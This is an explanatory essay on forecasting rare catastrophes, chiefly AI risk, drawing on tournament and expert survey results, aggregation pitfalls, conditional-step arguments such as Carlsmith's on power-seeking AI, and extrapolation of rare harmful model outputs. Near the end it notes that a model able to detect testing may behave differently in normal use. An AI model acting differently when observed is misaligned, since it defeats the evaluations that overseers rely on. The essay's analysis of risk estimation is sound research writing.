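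In a later test by some of the same researchers, however, extremizing made forecasts less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting system based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Extremizing with the factor of 1.73 made the system's Brier score 1.7% worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten times as many runs, without extremizing, improved the score by 6.6%.

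Random error may explain part of the difference. Since more averaging helped so much, the original forecasts must have contained a lot of noise, and multiplying log odds by 1.73 multiplies the noise too. Yuan and colleagues also asked their system for the probability that each event would not happen, which should equal 100% minus the probability that it would. Extremizing raised the average squared violation of this rule by 61%. The newer system may also have hedged less. A multiplier of 1.73 doesn't suit every language model, so a developer who changes the model has to measure the bias again.

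Yuan and colleagues propose using a smaller trained model instead of a fixed formula. It reads the system's reasoning on a group of related questions and revises the forecasts together, which improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. This fits the point about the stuck gate and the storm, since the reasons contain information that the numbers don't.

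Other recent systems learn their corrections from data or avoid extremizing. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines forecasts from weaker language models by averaging either probabilities or log odds, with weights learned from past forecasts. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether company mergers will go through. The system tells the model to start from how often similar mergers were completed, then takes the median of five answers, so a single answer of 0% or 100% can't determine the result.

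*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses Platt scaling with a constant term, so that

corrected log odds = a × original log odds + c

For ForecastBench, it also allows a separate adjustment for each source of questions. The constant, which is fitted to the data, determines which forecast the adjustment leaves unchanged. With a factor of 1.73 and no constant, that forecast is 50%. A constant of 3.36 would make it 1%, as needed for a set of questions with a 1% base rate.

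Fitting that constant requires examples of the events happening. If a source has 300 questions and a base rate of 1%, only about three events will have happened, and one more or one fewer would noticeably change the correction. At a base rate of 0.1%, there would most likely be none, and a method that optimizes the log score would then lower every forecast from that source as far as its other settings allowed.

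## Forecasting rare AI catastrophes

No AI system has killed a tenth of humanity, so forecasters of such a disaster have no base rate and no resolved cases they could use to fit a correction. A forecast of extinction by 2100 is also far outside the range of time spans and probabilities that tournaments and intelligence studies have tested.

### The 2022 estimates

The best-known forecasts come from the XPT, the 2022 tournament on global catastrophes. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with its organizer, FRI, gives the medians for catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction, in which AI reduces the population to below 5,000.

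| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Forecasters made their last changes in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these numbers show what people thought then.

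The experts' estimate of extinction risk is eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting may not fully explain the gap, because the groups also differed in other ways. About 42% of the XPT's experts across all subjects had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, which might include the belief that AI could kill everyone. The experts' 3% is the median of 29 people who chose to spend months on such questions, and AI researchers in general may think differently.

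### What rounding and averaging do to the numbers

Rounding to whole percents turns the superforecasters' 0.38% into 0 and leaves the experts' 3% unchanged, so an eightfold disagreement looks like a disagreement about whether AI could cause extinction at all. It also hides how the superforecasters ranked the dangers. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), and nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens (0.01%). All three estimates round to 0 while their estimate for extinction from any cause stays at 1%, so the rounded figures no longer show where that risk comes from.

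The choice between mean and median matters as much. If five of the 88 superforecasters gave extinction a 20% chance, they would contribute 1.1 percentage points to the group's mean, three times the median of 0.38%. If those five said 1% instead, they would contribute less than 0.06 points, and the median would stay the same.

The problem is worst when a group splits into two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. Those concerned about AI gave a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%.

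| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Median | Anything from 0.12% to 20% |
| Median with one more concerned member | 20% |
| Median with one more skeptic | 0.12% |

Whoever recruits the participants can therefore decide the median by inviting one more person. Publishing both camps' numbers would be better, because almost nobody in the project believed 10% or 1.7%.

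### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe of the same size as the XPT's, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The survey didn't cover extinction. Experts answered for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

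| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% estimate for rapid progress is below the 12% that the XPT's experts gave in 2022. Different people answered, so this doesn't show that anyone has become less worried, but there is no sign that four years of fast progress raised expert estimates.

Other recent estimates sound far more alarming because they cover smaller disasters. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, so LEAP's threshold is roughly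 800 times higher.

The Queensland estimates are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens by then, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The two surveys agree only if the Queensland risks overlap heavily or if taking action makes a big difference. Asking about 24 risks separately may also have inflated the answers, as it does when other events are split into parts.

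### The record on AI progress

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests. Three used the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, where AI reached gold level in July 2025.

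| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise on a 2.3% forecast proves little, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees one in every 43 such forecasts. But AI did better than expected on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes. They weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 1 in 43. The superforecasters' joint forecast was thus somewhere between these two figures, and the experts' was between 1 in 12 and 1 in 500.

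The forecasters expected too much progress in green technology, so they weren't simply slow to expect change. The median superforecaster thought machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert said 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

More recent AI forecasts have the same bias as the XPT's. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

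Todd's best example for rare events is the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard math problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of that kind. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. If the researchers had thought a solution equally likely in any year, their median would have implied a chance of about 4% by then. Todd's forecast was 7% by December 2027.

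Scoring forecasts early can exaggerate how much they underestimated progress, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low before then but not too high. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now.

Forecasts for 2025 alone did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. Forecasters can evidently get a typical outcome nearly right a year ahead, but an accurate median is little evidence that they judge the tails well. The same group may still give a 2% chance to unusually fast progress that deserves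 15%.

### What the misses mean for catastrophe forecasts

These results are a good reason to distrust low probabilities for fast AI progress. Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that the superforecasters were too skeptical, so that AI advances they put at 2.3% happened 30% of the time. The Olympiad result is 13 times as likely if that is true as if the superforecasters were well calibrated, so it would raise the reader's 20% to 77%. The same reader would also have reason to doubt the superforecasters' 1% probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The XPT's experts put this at 9%.

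The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction isn't necessarily too low by a similar factor. Powerful AI could arrive early and still not kill anyone, because extinction also requires it to have a reason to kill people and a way to overcome their defenses. After the tournament, XPT participants answered some survey questions about this, assuming that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, had arrived by 2070.

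| Extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row differs from the main results because only some participants answered the later survey.)

A superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise her risk estimate for 2100 about fourfold, to 1%, which is still half the experts' unconditional estimate. Most of the gap between the groups comes from their views on what happens after AGI exists, and test scores provide almost no evidence about that.

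LEAP's experts give a similar result. If progress will be either slow or rapid, and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, then raising the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50% raises the overall risk from 2.8% to 6%. Greatly underestimating the chance of rapid progress would therefore roughly halve the forecast risk. That error matters, but it is much smaller than the tenfold errors possible elsewhere in the argument.

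In the XPT, the people who forecast the near future best did not agree about the distant future. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that no relationship exists, because accuracy barely varied. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, and luck on 38 questions would hide any real differences between individuals. For now, neither those who are worried about long-run risk nor those who aren't have a better forecasting record. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

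### When a fraction of a percent matters

Some AI risks are small each year but large enough to affect policy now. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study gives the median expert's answers.

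| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

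If a form accepts only whole percents, 1.25% rounds to 1% and 0.4% rounds to 0, so the safeguards seem to remove the danger. If it accepts only multiples of 5%, every number in the table rounds to 0, so the safeguards seem to have no effect.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a similar danger, epidemics caused by lone attackers. It estimates that AI might raise their annual probability from 0.15% to 1.0% if it made many more science graduates able to synthesize the viruses and helped them plan attacks. It values this increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The increase of 0.85 percentage points happens to equal the reduction from the safeguards. If the epidemics are equally deadly, the safeguards are therefore worth about $100 billion a year, and a government could justify spending $20 billion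 a year on them. If all the probabilities were ten times too high, the safeguards would be worth only $10 billion a year, and spending $20 billion on them would be a mistake.

Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which estimate is right. The chance of that happening is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. If the experts stand by their forecasts, they should now put the annual risk nearer 1.5% than 0.3%.

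But many forecasters overestimated how much language models would help amateurs with laboratory work, which is different from doing well on a written test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomized trial that measured how much the models improved people's laboratory skills. After learning the result, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left them unchanged, and nine raised them.

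Their original median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them had said 0.005% or less and a quarter had said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the forecasts spanned a 200-fold range. The people who had forecast the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18%, a tiny difference compared with the disagreement within either group.

### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

One way to support a small number without a track record is to break the event into conditional steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power. As Hadshar summarizes it, Carlsmith's argument gives these probabilities by 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

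| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building advanced AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives 13.5%. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, which implies a 37% chance of catastrophe if all four steps happen.

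Small errors build up in such a chain. If each of the four numbers were ten points higher, the product would be 25%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 6%. Independent errors partly cancel, so if four numbers are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.25, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 2.4. A generally pessimistic person will tend to err in the same direction every time.

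Errors in the individual steps compound more in longer chains. Six steps at 30% each give 0.07%, while six steps at 40% give 0.41%, nearly six times as much. Few forecasters have a record good enough to show whether their 30% should have been 40%, so even if no step has an extreme probability, multiplying them can't show whether a risk is nearer 0.1% or 0.4%.

The method also fails if the forecaster treats linked steps as independent. Suppose an AI company has two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. But if a shared flaw disables both 0.1% of the time, the chance that both fail is about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

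A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, and ten separate routes with a 0.1% chance each add up to about 1%. This explains some of the disagreement in the XPT. Skeptical participants listed obstacles that any attempt at extinction would have to overcome, such as human defenses and the millions of people in remote places. Worried participants listed possible weapons, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. A good estimate has to multiply the chances of overcoming each obstacle, which lowers the total, and add the chances from each weapon, which raises it.

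### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can give a tiny probability and still contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not destroy the Earth. They pointed out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound,

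P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an AI developer calculates a 0.01% chance that a new model will cause a disaster. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and that the risk in that case would be 2%. The total is 0.0095% + 0.1%, or about 0.11%, eleven times the developer's number. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer did more work that lowered the calculated risk to 0.0001%, the total would still be 0.10%. Paying somebody to look for mistakes would be more useful. If they could lower the chance of a flaw from 5% to 0.5%, the total would fall to 0.02%.

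The correction has much less effect on high estimates. If an argument implies a 5% risk but has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 0.1% if it were wrong, the overall risk is about 3.5%.

The weak point is the 2% estimate of the risk if the developer's argument fails. The argument is no help in estimating that risk because it is assumed to have failed, so the reviewer needs another source, such as how often new technologies have caused disasters. If she thinks the risk would be 0.02% instead, the total is 0.0105% and the correction hardly matters. The formula shows that someone has to choose this number, and that people shouldn't accept a probability far below the error rate of those who calculated it.

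### Scoring forecasters on what others predict

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a way to give forecasters feedback before 2100. The organizers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. The teams can find out within days how close they came. If they can't communicate and each expects the other to work hard, the best way to predict the other's answer is to work out the right one. The organizers have to prevent collusion and discourage easy guesses, such as both teams settling on 1%. Karger and colleagues report that, on questions that resolve soon, reciprocal scores agree closely with ordinary accuracy.

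The XPT used a version of this method for its long-run questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and experts. The participants whose predictions of others were most accurate were less worried.

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Experts | 3% | 0.24% |

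If skill at predicting others is a sign of accuracy, the headline numbers should fall by a factor of four or more. But the best fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with each other.

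The method also can't detect an error that everyone shares. If the right answer is 3% and both teams say 0.4%, both get perfect scores. A team member who has found good evidence for 3%, and knows the other team hasn't seen it, will score best by predicting 0.4%. Someone would have scored very well by correctly guessing that superforecasters would give the Olympiad gold medal about a 2% chance, without learning anything about mathematics or AI.

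Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to mistake for probabilities of the events themselves. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* say the institute presented them that way in its report, which it later corrected.

### Extrapolating rare model behavior

AI is easier to forecast than wars and epidemics in one respect, because developers can test the same model thousands of times. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test prompts, the rule of three sets an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of such answers. At that rate, a model that receives a billion prompts would still give three million dangerous answers.

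Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same tests. They estimate how likely the model was to misbehave on each prompt, even if that chance was one in a million, instead of recording only whether it did. They then use the most dangerous prompts to measure how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Like Taleb, they rely on extreme value theory.

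For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^6 chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, which is the kind of power law that Jones and colleagues fit, the worst prompts would look like this:

| Prompts | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
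|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

A developer could run 1,000 tests without getting a harmful answer and still learn from them that one is likely to appear once the model has millions of users.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on up to a thousand times as many prompts as they used to make them. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion prompts is a million-fold extrapolation, well beyond that range. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Criminals who search for weaknesses will find dangerous prompts much faster than random sampling would, and a model that can detect testing may behave differently in normal use.

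A forecast of a model's behavior can supply one of the probabilities needed to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. This is valuable because the other probabilities are usually estimated by judgment alone. They matter even if the forecast is perfect, because most people who receive dangerous instructions won't follow them, and most who try will fail.

### Whether to act on such numbers

The best reason to leave these estimates out of decisions is that they change too much for reasons unrelated to the risk. The public's median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell 600,000-fold when FRI changed how it asked the question. Published estimates by individuals also vary widely. Hadshar lists one of 0.0005% for extinction by 2120 and Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe over the same period. The definitions differ somewhat, but that can't explain a 20,000-fold difference.

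Unstable estimates also lead people to worry about the wrong risks. Suppose 20 possible disasters each have a true probability of 0.01%, and estimates of them are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest of the 20 estimates will usually be around 0.7%. A government that spends its money on the disaster with the highest estimate will then be responding mostly to estimation error. Moving each estimate toward the group average reduces this problem, but the government would have to know how unreliable the estimates are.

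Karger and colleagues reply that forecasts don't have to be very good to be useful when the stakes are this high. They argue that even modest gains in information about the next one to five years would save a huge number of lives in expectation. They think the most useful forecasters will notice warning signs early and update in time for smaller policy changes, even if they can't see decades ahead. As Tetlock's side argued against Taleb, people who decline to give a probability are still making a judgment about how likely the event is.

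Forecasters can also agree on priorities while disagreeing about probabilities. The XPT asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their probabilities of extinction from AI differed eightfold. The exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. On that question, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second in the survey after the tournament.

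How accurate the probability needs to be depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a $10 billion program would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. The bioterrorism report's figures imply a value of about $8 million per death avoided, so the program is worth its cost if it prevents about 1,200 deaths in expectation. With eight billion people alive, that requires an extinction risk of only 0.00015%. The program would be worthwhile even if the superforecasters' 0.38% were 2,000 times too high, but not if the public's lower answer of 1 in 30 million were right. The assumption that the program cuts the risk by a tenth needs its own evidence.

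If a measure costs $10 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might, the same reduction justifies it only if the risk is above 0.15%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is above that threshold, but the estimate of 0.088% from those who were best at predicting others' forecasts is below it. The estimates differ by a factor of about four, which is enough to change the decision, and no existing method can estimate the risk that precisely.
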